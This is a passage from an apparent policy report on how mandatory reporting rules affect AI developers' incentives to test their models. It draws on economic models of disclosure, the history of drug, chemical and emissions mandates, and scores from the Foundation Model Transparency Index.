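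Suppose, for example, that buyers' valuations of a product are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that it costs nothing to make. The harm it does to each buyer is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8. Buyers subtract the harm they expect, h, from what they are willing to pay, so at a price p the firm sells to a share 1 − h − p of them. Its most profitable price is (1 − h)/2, which gives a profit of (1 − h)²/4. The firm therefore earns 0.25 if buyers know the product is harmless and 0.01 if they know it is harmful. If they know nobody has tested it, they expect a harm of 0.4 and the firm earns 0.09.

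If disclosure is compulsory, a firm that tests has an even chance of earning 0.25 or 0.01, an average of 0.13. Without the test it would earn 0.09, so the test is worth 0.04. The test has value even though the firm must publish a bad result, because a good result raises its profit more than a bad one lowers it.

If disclosure is voluntary and half of the firms test, the testers with harmless products announce their results and the other testers say nothing. The silent firms are then the half of all firms that never tested, whose expected harm is 0.4, and the quarter that tested and know their harm is 0.8. Buyers cannot tell these two groups apart, so they expect a harm of 0.533 from any silent firm, which leaves it a profit of 0.054.

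| | Compulsory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after a good result | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Profit after a bad result | 0.01 | 0.054 |
| Average profit with a test | 0.13 | 0.152 |
| Profit without a test | 0.09 | 0.054 |
| Value of the test to the firm | 0.04 | 0.098 |

Firms whose tests cost between 0.04 and 0.098 stop testing when disclosure becomes compulsory. If a test costs 0.05 for half of the firms and 0.2 for the other half, the first half test when disclosure is voluntary, and no firm tests when it is compulsory.

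The freedom to hide a bad result explains only 0.022 of the difference between the two values. The other 0.036 comes from buyers' suspicion. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent firm is hiding a bad result, which hurts firms that have not tested. A duty to disclose removes this penalty for not testing, because buyers then take silence to mean that the firm has no result to report.

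#### Less testing can still be better for society

Polinsky and Shavell construct numerical cases in which compulsory disclosure leaves society better off and others in which it leaves society worse off. In the example above, profits and buyers' gains, minus harm and the cost of tests, come to 0.135 per firm under the compulsory rule and 0.130 under the voluntary one, even though nobody learns anything under the compulsory rule. The voluntary rule does worse because firms that find harm keep selling without a warning, while buyers become too wary of untested products.

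Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, argues that voluntary disclosure makes sellers spend too much on acquiring information. He distinguishes information that can raise a product's value from mere foreknowledge, which can't. If a seller pays to discover a defect and then sells to a buyer who doesn't know about it, the seller gains at the buyer's expense, and the money spent on the test has improved nothing. These arguments concern welfare, but the models also consistently predict that compulsory disclosure leaves fewer firms informed about their own products.

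#### Sellers who already suspect something

Sellers often have a hunch about what a test will show. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, give the example of a homeowner who, after ten years in a house, suspects that underground water is threatening its foundations. A surveyor could find out whether there is water, and the owner or a buyer could then repair any damage. If owners must disclose a surveyor's report, those with the worst suspicions avoid hiring one, so that buyers will assume their houses are average. Owners who are fairly sure that their foundations are sound do hire surveyors, to distinguish their houses from the others, so the houses that get surveyed are the ones that need it least.

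A model in which firms have private hunches about their test results probably describes AI developers better than one in which everyone starts equally ignorant. A developer has usually tested the previous model and watched the new one during training, so it has some idea which tests would produce awkward results. Outsiders can treat a missing test as a bad sign, and Polinsky and Shavell note that buyers would do so if firms had private hunches. That gives firms a reason to test even when disclosure is mandatory, provided outsiders notice that the test is missing.

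Bar-Gill and Porat also find that voluntary disclosure becomes more attractive if the seller can act on what it learns before the sale. AI developers can often do that by retraining a model or adding safeguards. Whether a reporting duty discourages them from testing depends on what they have to report. A developer that only has to describe the finished model can find a problem, fix it and publish the results of the second test. If it also has to publish the first results, it has more to lose by testing.

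The two also propose requiring disclosure only after the contract is signed, which preserves more of the incentive to investigate than requiring it beforehand. California's transparency report is due by the day of release, so it lacks this advantage.

### What stricter enforcement does

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, ask what would happen if regulators fined companies that failed to post the results of their clinical trials. Congress made posting mandatory after several drug scandals. In one, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and was later found to have failed to warn of the danger earlier. Campaigners then complained that regulators rarely fined anyone for ignoring the posting rule.

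In the model, a product is either good or harmful, and a firm can pay for a test that sometimes reveals which. If the firm publishes nothing, an agency inspects the product. The agency detects a harmful product with probability ρ, and when it does, it also learns whether the firm knew. A firm with a bad result will publish it if the expected fine, ρF, is at least as large as the expected profit from hiding the result, which is (1 − ρ) times what the firm earns when inspectors find nothing.

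A large enough fine therefore stops firms from hiding bad results. But a firm that was willing to pay for a test only because it could hide the result has less reason to test. Inspections also weaken the incentive to test, because buyers trust a product more when inspectors find nothing, and a firm that can sell an untested product at a good price has little to gain from testing it.

In one example from Dahm and colleagues, two firms in different markets face the same inspectors. With a 34% chance of detection and a fine of 990, the first firm tests and reports honestly, while the second tests but hides bad results. Total welfare is 1,227. If the regulator raises the chance of detection to 36% and the fine to 1,000, the second firm can no longer profit from hiding bad results, but its customers now trust it enough to buy without proof, so it stops testing and welfare falls to 933. Dahm and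 colleagues chose these numbers to show that this can happen, and they say that enforcement improved welfare in many of the examples they tried. Still, the example should worry anyone who expects government testing simply to add to developers' own testing. If CAISI examines a model and finds nothing, customers may care less about whether the developer tested it.

Penalties for nondisclosure can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who owes damages to buyers for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of being caught increase, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing.

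#### Testing in private

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal 2022) models a firm that may refuse to run tests even when they cost nothing. A regulator decides whether the firm's product stays on the market, and it demands more evidence of safety than the firm would. Suppose the regulator wants to be 80% sure that the product is safe, the firm would settle for 30%, and the evidence so far supports 80%. Another test might reveal a danger serious enough that both would want the product withdrawn. But it might instead lower confidence only to 60%, and the regulator would then withdraw a product that the firm still considers safe enough to sell. If the regulator can see every test, the firm may therefore prefer to stop testing.

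A firm that can test in private has no reason to stop testing. It discloses results that convince it to withdraw the product but withholds those that raise only mild doubts. The regulator loses some information but learns of serious dangers that might otherwise have gone undiscovered. Herresthal shows that private testing leaves both the firm and the regulator better off when their standards are far apart and the regulator is initially inclined to keep the product. When their standards are close, the firm would have run all the tests in public anyway, so private testing only lets it hide results.

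For AI, the gap between how much testing a developer wants and how much a regulator wants probably depends on the kind of harm. A developer whose model leaks its customers' data will suffer along with them, so it may want almost as much testing as a regulator does. If the model slightly raises the chance of an attack on strangers, the developer bears a much smaller share of the harm.

### Requiring the tests themselves

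All of these results concern firms that are free not to test. Polinsky and Shavell concede that disclosure would no longer discourage testing if the government could perfectly control how much information firms acquire. It could then order the right tests and require firms to publish the results.

They doubt that regulators know enough to do this, citing US safety rules for bicycles and mattresses. Bicycle manufacturers must test the brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but they don't have to test them for a heavier rider or find out how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test a longer fire or check whether the smoke is poisonous. Both rules make firms learn something, since every bicycle maker knows how its brakes perform for a 150-pound rider, but firms have as little reason as before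 to test beyond what the rules require.

Regulators also don't know what a test costs each firm. In the worked example, ordering only the firms with cheap tests to run and publish them would raise welfare to 0.140 per firm, higher than under either rule without a duty to test. Ordering every firm to do so would reduce it to 0.070, because half of them would spend 0.2 on a test worth much less. A legislature considering evaluations for frontier models faces the same problem, and will probably handle it better for cheap automated tests than for expensive laboratory studies.

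DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, conclude that when the seller chooses the test, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for passing. A statement that a model stayed below a danger threshold is a pass/fail result, so it doesn't reveal how close the model came to the threshold.

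The EU's demand for open-ended testing partly avoids the bicycle problem, but it is harder to check whether a developer looked hard enough than whether it ran a named test. Firms may not follow even specific orders. Dahm and colleagues point out that drug companies often fail to carry out the trials that regulators require after approving a drug.

### Why ignorance can be safer in court

The models suggest that liability could solve the problem. If a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, even when it was careful, buyers no longer need to worry about that harm and the firm gains nothing by hiding it. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. Their original results still hold under the more common negligence rule, which makes firms pay only if they were careless.

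Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, explains why actual courts fall short of this. Someone who sues a chemical manufacturer over a cancer that appeared decades after exposure has to prove that the chemical probably caused it. That takes research the manufacturer is best placed to do. If the manufacturer has done none, the plaintiff usually has no case, a result Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". She adds that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce.

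A manufacturer that does investigate faces what she calls a "penalty for knowledge". If its study reveals a risk, plaintiffs' lawyers can use the study as evidence. Some courts protect companies whose research was state of the art, but others don't, and a jury may decide that a good research programme fell slightly short of that standard. A company that reports worrying research to regulators can also expect demands for further tests or restrictions on sales, while one that reports no knowledge of any danger will probably be left alone.

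Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot answer from those that nobody has paid to answer. Courts make the victim bear the loss when either kind goes unanswered, even though the manufacturer could have answered the second kind at modest expense. She proposes making manufacturers responsible for a basic level of testing.

She also cites a study of nine companies which found that, when departments split design work, managers can mistakenly assume that someone else has tested for safety. A company can therefore remain ignorant without anyone choosing to. Requiring someone to complete a form might help with this, even if it does nothing about deliberate ignorance.

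Her argument applies to some AI harms better than others. She limits it to injuries that appear late and have many possible causes, because victims can much more easily prove what caused a sudden or distinctive injury. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network, investigators may trace the attack through computer logs without any research by the developer. Proving that years of conversation with a chatbot worsened someone's depression would be more like proving that a chemical caused a cancer. Courts can also weaken the immunity by asking what a developer should have foreseen, as California wants them to do in its suit against OpenAI.

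### How well the models fit AI developers

Whatever the law requires anyone to publish, AI developers need tests to find out whether a new training method has worked. The value of testing for development can easily outweigh the discouraging effect of a reporting duty. If a test in the worked example also saves the firm 0.02 in development costs, it is worth 0.06 under compulsory disclosure, so firms that can run it for 0.05 keep testing.

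Firms also test their models to help sell them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) observes that companies publish capability results because this helps them compete, but that reporting risks could expose them to lawsuits. Only 4 of the 13 companies it examined evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other nine tested but withheld the results, so a firm with bad results can pass for one that never tested.

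Customers may also pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses build products on an AI system and bear costs when it is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer system. In this model, competition among those businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. A bank that wants a reliable assistant for its customers, for example, gives the developer a commercial reason to find out how often the assistant goes wrong.

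The bank has much less reason to care whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers suffer the harm, and they pay less for a product when they learn of a risk. The catastrophes covered by the American state laws would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developer. A reassuring result therefore earns little extra revenue, while an alarming one can bring regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity. The models' pessimistic prediction is most plausible for tests for catastrophic risks, which the laws mainly cover.

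Some tests belong in both groups. A model that is good at finding software flaws will sell well to programmers and may also approach the developer's threshold for cyberattack risk. The developer will want to measure that skill anyway, so a reporting duty is more likely to affect how it describes the result than whether it runs the test.

The models also assume that a developer either tests or doesn't, when in practice it can test with little effort. A duty to disclose could therefore leave the number of tests unchanged but reduce the effort developers put into eliciting their systems' capabilities, and a count of published evaluations would not show the difference.

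Published safety frameworks have the opposite effect. When a developer has promised a particular test, outsiders know it should have a result and can ask why it hasn't published one. This brings the market closer to Grossman's example, in which everyone knows the seller has counted the apples, but only for the tests the developer chose to promise.

### Disclosures that nobody reads

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider object more generally that the people mandated disclosure is meant to help rarely read it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a related argument about AI, that disclosure rules may be feasible and inexpensive to adopt yet give consumers no protection they can act on. Bommasani and colleagues discuss a similar worry called "transparency washing", the pursuit of openness in place of real change. They reply that journalists, academics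 and governments can use public documents on everyone's behalf, particularly if someone has planned how to analyse them.

Their reply is reasonable for system cards, which specialists do read. It also means most of a developer's readers may be looking for faults. If customers ignore a good result while lawyers and reporters use a bad one against the developer, publication penalises the developer for testing, with almost no benefit. If nobody read the document, a duty to report would neither encourage nor discourage testing.

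A developer can learn from a test even if no outsider sees the results. In Herresthal's model, for example, the firm withdraws a dangerous product because of tests it ran in private. So the objection that disclosures go unread weakens the case for publishing results much more than the case for requiring tests. A law meant only to teach developers about their own systems could require them to run tests and report the results confidentially to a regulator. Developers would then have less to fear from testing, but they would lose the corrections of outside experts.

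## What earlier mandates taught makers of drugs and chemicals, and company managers

Drug makers have been legally required to test for much longer than AI developers, and their history is the best evidence that such a requirement makes companies find things out. The evidence that companies learn from being required to report is weaker. Companies that must publish their pollution figures have often polluted less afterward, but it is hard to tell whether they learned something from the figures or already knew them and disliked having them made public.

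### Drugs that nobody had shown to work

A 1938 law required American companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress passed the law after an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. Companies usually did not have to show that a drug worked, and an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened.

FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a set of posters on the agency's history, describes how drug regulation changed after thalidomide. In 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer handling the application, refused to approve it because there was little clinical evidence and no data on long-term toxicity. Merrell nevertheless distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 American patients. By the autumn of 1961,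 foreign health officials had linked it to severe birth defects, which Merrell had not discovered despite supplying the drug to so many people.

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, using well-controlled clinical studies run by qualified experts. It also authorised a review of the drugs approved since 1938 on safety alone, about 4,000 of which were still on sale. Between 1966 and 1969, thirty six-member expert panels examined the evidence that companies submitted for about 3,400 products and 16,000 approved uses. They found 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. By 1984 the FDA had nearly finished acting on the panels' work, and it judged about a third of the drugs ineffective.

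"Ineffective" here means that a drug failed the review because it lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness for a use on its label, as FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains. Some of the failed drugs may well have worked, but their makers had sold them for years, in some cases decades, without finding out whether they did.

The companies probably learned less from the panels than the public did, because the panels rated evidence the companies already had in their files. Companies learned more when the FDA designed further trials for some of the old drugs, and when they had to test new ones. According to the FDA, many companies set up rigorous research programmes with controlled trials for the first time after 1962. The FDA wrote this in celebration of its own law, and there was no exempt group of American drug makers to compare against. Still, the state of the evidence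 on older drugs suggests that companies had been in no hurry to collect it voluntarily.

The FDA's review of old drugs is unfinished. It published its latest final decision in May 2026, on tablets combining oestrogen and androgen. Five proceedings with docket numbers from the 1970s remain open, including one on amphetamines. Companies may keep selling a drug while its proceeding is open, so they lose no sales by waiting, whereas the maker of a new drug loses sales every month until the FDA decides.

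Companies also seem to produce about as much evidence as the regulator requires. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024, while the FDA was becoming more flexible about evidence. The number of studies supporting each approval fell steadily, and from 2017 the most common number was one. Part of the decline may reflect a shift towards rare diseases, which have few patients to study.

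According to recent evidence, companies carry out most of the studies they owe after a drug is approved. RAPS's *Study* (2026), a news report from a professional society for regulatory staff, describes research in *JAMA Network Open* on studies that the FDA required, or companies promised, at the time of approval. Companies completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the vast majority of the results. This record is better than the one Dahm and colleagues described, and it suggests that specific orders to test can work even after a product is on sale.

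### Trials in children, with and without compulsion

Before 1997, more than 80% of approved drugs had labels with no information about use in children, according to the FDA. Companies could sell a drug for adults without testing it in children, and doctors could still prescribe it to children. Congress first offered companies a reward for running the missing trials and later made some trials compulsory.

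The two approaches now operate side by side. Under the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002, the FDA asks a company to run paediatric studies, and a company that agrees and completes them gets six extra months of protection from competitors. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 makes studies compulsory and offers no reward. According to the FDA's comparison of the two, the 2003 act covers only a drug's approved uses and exempts most drugs for rare diseases. Under both acts, the label must describe the studies "regardless of whether the studies are positive, negative or inconclusive".

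*Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients*, a review of how pharmacists adapt medicines for children, reports that 768 products received new paediatric labelling between 2002 and 2019. The compulsory law alone accounted for 63% of them, the voluntary one for 21%, and both together for 16%. The review takes this as a sign that compulsion is more effective. The counts don't quite prove that, because the compulsory law applies to far more drugs by default, and calculating a success rate would require knowing how many drugs each law reached. However, companies would probably have skipped most of the compulsory studies if the law hadn't required them, because they got no reward for running them and could already reach these patients through adult approval.

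These laws therefore come closer than any other mandate to meeting all three conditions for learning. The companies obtained facts they did not have and would not have sought, and those facts had to reach whoever approved the label. But not every label change reflects an important discovery. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, which follows drugs approved from 2011 to 2023, counts a label as changed if the company added any result from a required study.

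The voluntary law combines optional testing with compulsory disclosure, which economists expect to discourage testing. Many companies accept the FDA's request anyway because the reward is large. For a drug with sales of $1 billion a year, six months of extra protection covers about $500 million in sales. An AI law could offer a similar reward, perhaps by giving developers some legal protection for problems they find and report themselves.

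The European Union's Paediatric Regulation of 2007 also led to many new trials. By 2016 there were more than 1,000 investigation plans and over 260 authorisations specific to children. But only a third of the drugs on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines for children come in forms suited to a child's age. Most medicines on the list are old or off patent, so neither the American nor the European rules cover them.

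### Declaring the measure of success in advance

Registering a clinical trial means entering it in a public database together with the main outcome it will measure, ideally before the first patient joins. Congress created the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, through a 1997 law, and the leading medical journals began requiring registration in 2005. Registration makes researchers say what would count as success before they know the results, without requiring them to collect any more data.

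Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined the results of 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

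Among the 25 later trials, 12 had significant positive effects on some heart-related measure other than the one their researchers had declared. Without a declaration, those researchers might have presented that measure as the main result, and the success rate after 2000 might have looked much the same as before. In 23% of the earlier publications, readers could not tell which outcome was the main one.

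Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. The later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since 64% tested against a placebo, about the same as before. Commercial influence would have pushed results in the opposite direction. They could not rule out better ordinary care, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an advantage, or the institute's closer involvement in designing the trials. They say they have not shown that registration was the cause.

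Twelve of the 25 later trials on the paper's list received their first funding before 1997, so their researchers must have registered them after they were under way. One of them, the Women's Health Study, which tested aspirin and vitamin E, dates from 1991. Registration might still have stopped these researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it cannot have shaped how they set up the trials.

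Studies with larger samples find smaller differences or none. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials of the same treatment, using 322 trials from 67 pooled analyses. Trials with late or no registration showed larger benefits, with odds ratios about 19% more favourable to the treatment, but the 95% interval just included no difference (ratio 0.81, interval 0.65 to 1.02). In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) reported favourable results, against 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) found little evidence of a difference. Registration probably reduces exaggeration, but by much less than the fall from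 57% to 8% suggests.

Where registration works, researchers themselves may learn from it. A team that picks the best result from twenty measures can easily convince itself that a treatment works. An AI developer has even more freedom to do this, because staff can change the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring after seeing a first result. A safety framework that sets a danger threshold in advance limits this freedom somewhat, but only if it also specifies how testers will measure the model against the threshold. Recording those choices before a test would take a developer almost no effort.

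### Results that sponsors keep to themselves

American law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. This is purely a duty to report, and many sponsors ignore it. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no posted results for 29.6% of the studies that very probably fall under the rule. On March 30, 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. It says sponsors often fail to disclose negative results, which makes medical products look safer and more effective than they are.

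In October the FDA followed up with formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Results come late even for successful products. On average, results for the drugs in Kaplan's database took longer to post than the law allows.

Europe has a similar rule and a similar problem, but public sponsors there do worse than companies. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that, for trials completed in France in 2021, private sponsors had made results available within three years for 69% of theirs and public sponsors for only 21%. A public hospital has less to fear from a disappointing result than a company does, so a lack of staff or interest must explain many of the missing results. Regulators could address that more easily in AI, where the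 state laws cover a few large developers, than among thousands of hospitals and companies.

Posting trial results teaches the sponsor little, but other companies can learn from them. If one firm's drug has failed, a competitor that can read the results need not test a similar drug on another thousand patients. AI developers could save one another work in the same way if they disclosed failed safeguards as well as successful ones.

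### Chemicals sold without data

The United States long treated industrial chemicals in the opposite way from new drugs. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 declared that manufacturers should be responsible for developing adequate data on the effects of their chemicals, but companies could go on selling chemicals already in use without producing any. The lawyer David Roe examined the result in *Toxic Chemical Control Policy* (2002). He had led the Environmental Defense Fund's 1997 study *Toxic Ignorance*, which took a random sample of the roughly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or sold in quantities above a million pounds a year. For 71% of the sampled chemicals, the public record lacked even the basic screening results that the OECD, an international body, had defined as a minimum.

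The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the chemical industry's trade association then checked every chemical in the group instead of a sample. They found an even larger gap, at 93% and 94%. Industries rarely publish less flattering figures about themselves than their critics do, and the close agreement between the two results makes the number hard to dispute.

All three studies measured the public record, though, and some companies may have had tests that they never released. Manufacturers may therefore have known more than the figures suggest, but not less. For many chemicals they probably didn't know the hazards either, since they had little reason to pay for tests. Roe points out that federal law let the government restrict a chemical only if someone already knew with reasonable confidence that it was hazardous.

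*Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) extends Wagner's argument about the legal rewards of ignorance from lawsuits to environmental regulation. Only some new products, such as pesticides, and a few existing ones must undergo prescribed toxicity tests. Companies have to report an accidental spill only if they believe it exceeds a set quantity, so a company without good measurements may have nothing to report. Wagner adds that companies don't have to help develop methods for assessing harm, which leaves regulators to invent the tests.

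The *Toxic Ignorance* findings led to a voluntary programme, which Roe helped negotiate. Companies offered to supply the missing screening data for high-volume chemicals, but some chemicals never had a sponsor. Companies could also submit tests they had run years earlier, so the amount of data they submitted is a poor measure of how much they learned. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests.

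The European Union went further in 2007 with REACH, a chemicals law built on the rule "no data, no market". Companies must register each substance they make or import above a certain quantity, and submit more test data for larger quantities. The law requires them to find out about their substances, but they can usually start selling once they have filed a dossier that looks complete, long before an official reads it closely. German government scientists who audited dossiers for high-volume chemicals found many that lacked required data or gave no good reason for leaving out a test. Market access gave companies a stronger reason to file something than to file good science, and AI regulators who accept a developer's report on the day of release should expect the same.

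### California's reversed burden of proof

In 1986, California voters passed Proposition 65, which requires a business to warn people before exposing them to a chemical that the state lists as a known cause of cancer or reproductive harm. The business can skip the warning if it shows that the exposure is below a certain level of risk. If the science is unclear, the business must give the warning, whereas under federal law uncertainty had usually protected the manufacturer.

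This made industry want official limits. California regulators published 282 of them, called safe harbor numbers, in less than five years, and Roe reports that no company challenged any of them in court. The state spent about $5 million a year on the work. Over the same period, the EPA spent about $81 million a year on assessing chemical risks and produced, by Roe's estimate, less than a tenth as many standards. One important section of the federal Clean Air Act had produced seven standards in 20 years. Roe was the principal author of Proposition 65 and so is not a neutral judge of it, but the counts are easy to check.

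Neither companies nor regulators learned much new toxicology from this. The California officials relied mostly on studies that came, in Roe's words, "directly from EPA file cabinets", and the new incentive got someone to turn that existing knowledge into numbers. The law also gives a company no reason to study a chemical that is not on the list, because a business has to warn only about known hazards.

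California's limit for lead made companies learn about their own products. The limit, half a microgram a day, was at least ten times stricter than various federal standards, and the makers of glazed dishes, taps, water pumps, calcium supplements and antacids had to do substantial new work to comply. An antacid maker can't claim an exemption from the warning requirement without finding out how much lead a daily dose contains. A frontier AI law that worked this way would list certain abilities as dangerous and require developers to warn customers that a model may have them, unless the developers could show otherwise. Developers would then have a reason to test for everything on the list.

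### What factories learned by adding up their emissions

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in the same year. It requires factories to report how much of certain chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures for each site. Between 1988 and 1997, reported air emissions of known carcinogens and reproductive toxins fell by about half in most of the United States and by about 85% in California, where Proposition 65 also covered these chemicals. To test whether California was simply stricter about pollution, Roe looks at the inventory's other chemicals, which Proposition 65 did not cover. Their emissions fell no faster in California than elsewhere.

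This is good but imperfect evidence that disclosure changed what companies did. The companies reported their own figures, and some of the reductions may have been only on paper. Roe replies that accounting tricks would have produced a sudden drop in a year or two, whereas the figures for 261 chemicals fell steadily over a decade. A separate California law on toxic "hot spots", from the same years, may also have affected some of the same chemicals.

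It is much less clear that the companies learned anything. In Roe's account, people at the factories already knew how to make these reductions, and the prospect of publishing high figures gave them a reason to do so. Others say the companies discovered something new. Monsanto's chief executive, Richard Mahoney, publicly promised deep cuts in the company's air emissions after seeing its first figures in 1988. Plant engineers may have known about each leak without anyone having added up the total. The inventory accepts reasonable estimates and does not require new monitoring, so a company's main new task was to calculate that total, but a chief executive could still learn a great deal from it.

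Companies may also learn from other companies' figures. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) examines a later US rule that made large industrial sites report their greenhouse gas emissions. Sites reduced their emissions after the figures became public, and the evidence suggests that they used reports from similar sites to judge their own performance. Managers can learn from a competitor's figures that their own plant is less efficient than they thought. Such comparisons require a common measure, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide. AI developers cannot compare their results in this way if they report different hacking tests.

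### Managers and their own accounts

Accounting researchers have come closest to directly studying whether managers learn from preparing a legally required report. They can't observe what managers know, so they use companies' published forecasts of their own profits. If managers learn something new from preparing the report, those forecasts should become more accurate.

Cheng, Cho and Yang (2018), in *Financial Reporting Changes and the Internal Information Environment*, study a change in the American rules on goodwill, the amount a company pays for another business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. Companies used to write goodwill off gradually on a schedule. The new rule made them check regularly whether the business they had bought was still worth what their books claimed, which meant estimating its current value. After the change, the affected companies' forecasts became more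 accurate relative to those of other companies. To comply with the reporting rule, managers had to work out a number that many of them had not had before.

*Internal Control and Management Guidance* (2009), by Feng, Li and McVay, examines the checks that companies use to keep their accounts accurate. A US law passed after the Enron scandal made managers assess these checks and disclose serious weaknesses. Companies that reported weaknesses also issued less accurate forecasts, especially when the weaknesses affected their records of sales or costs. Their managers were apparently relying on the faulty records themselves. The study shows that poor internal information misleads managers, but not that the duty to report fixed the problem.

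Shroff (2017) studies investment decisions instead of forecasts in *Corporate Investment and Changes in GAAP*. Companies altered their investment after changes in GAAP, the American accounting rules, partly in ways that suggest managers had learned something while complying. Investment may also have changed because the new accounting figures affected companies' loan agreements.

Researchers could apply the forecasting method to AI by having a developer's staff write down the score they expect from the model before each evaluation. If staff were learning about their systems from a mandate, their predictions should improve. Repeated large errors would show which parts of the model they understand least.

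### What carries over to AI

The law can require drug trials partly because the company and the regulator can agree on what a trial should measure. According to the AI Now Institute, FDA staff and manufacturers settle on end points beforehand, and they may accept a substitute, such as a shrinking tumour, when the real outcome would take too long to observe. AI testers need substitutes for safety, because they cannot let a model help with a real biological attack to see whether it succeeds. They instead use safe, measurable stand-ins called proxy tasks.

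Substitute measures can mislead even in medicine, where doctors can eventually compare them with what happens to patients. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which is on Kaplan and Irvin's list, tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats well. Doctors expected the drugs to save lives, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who didn't. An AI developer may never be able to check a proxy task this way, because the catastrophe it stands for has not happened.

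Chemicals and drugs also stay the same after approval. Lead is as poisonous now as when California set its limit, and the AI Now Institute contrasts a drug, which it calls "a fixed object", with AI systems, which vary by nature. A company can test a chemical by itself and expect the result to be useful wherever people encounter that chemical, but an AI model's abilities depend partly on the tools and software that someone connects to it. The expert panels of the 1960s could also work through a list of approved uses, which a general-purpose model does not have. A developer therefore learns less from one compulsory test of an AI model than a drug maker learns from one good trial.

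In other respects a duty to test suits AI better than drugs. A drug trial can take years and puts patients at risk, whereas a developer can run many automated evaluations overnight and repeat them freely. An AI developer that finds a problem can often fix it and test again, but a drug company that finds a serious side effect often has to abandon the drug, because changing the molecule means starting again.

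## What studies of published AI safety documents show

AI developers published safety frameworks and system cards for several years before any law required them to, and researchers have scored many of these documents. The scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ greatly from what they know. A developer may test its model thoroughly but publish little about the results, or publish a long report containing only tests it would have run anyway. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard format for test results, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers treat a high score for complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing.

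### The transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities began the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023. It gives each company up to 100 points for publishing specific facts about its flagship model and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
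| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own searches for six | 41 | 95 |

The average score rose and then fell, but the researchers changed their method each time. In 2024 companies could put previously unpublished facts in the reports they submitted, which explains much of that year's improvement. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says they made several harder to meet. They also scored xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Midjourney for the first time. The 17-point fall is therefore a poor measure of how much companies' behaviour changed, but some companies did disclose less. In 2024 AI21 Labs, for example, published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

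Most of the 100 indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* cover facts that a company almost certainly knows, such as what its model cost to build or who supplied the computing power. Only 14 concern a model's capabilities, its risks and the measures taken against them. A company that loses a point for not publishing its costs knows what it spent but is reluctant to share the figure.

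The indicator on overlap between training and test data is more revealing. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. No company adequately disclosed how much overlap there was, and because measuring it takes work, in this case some companies may not know themselves.

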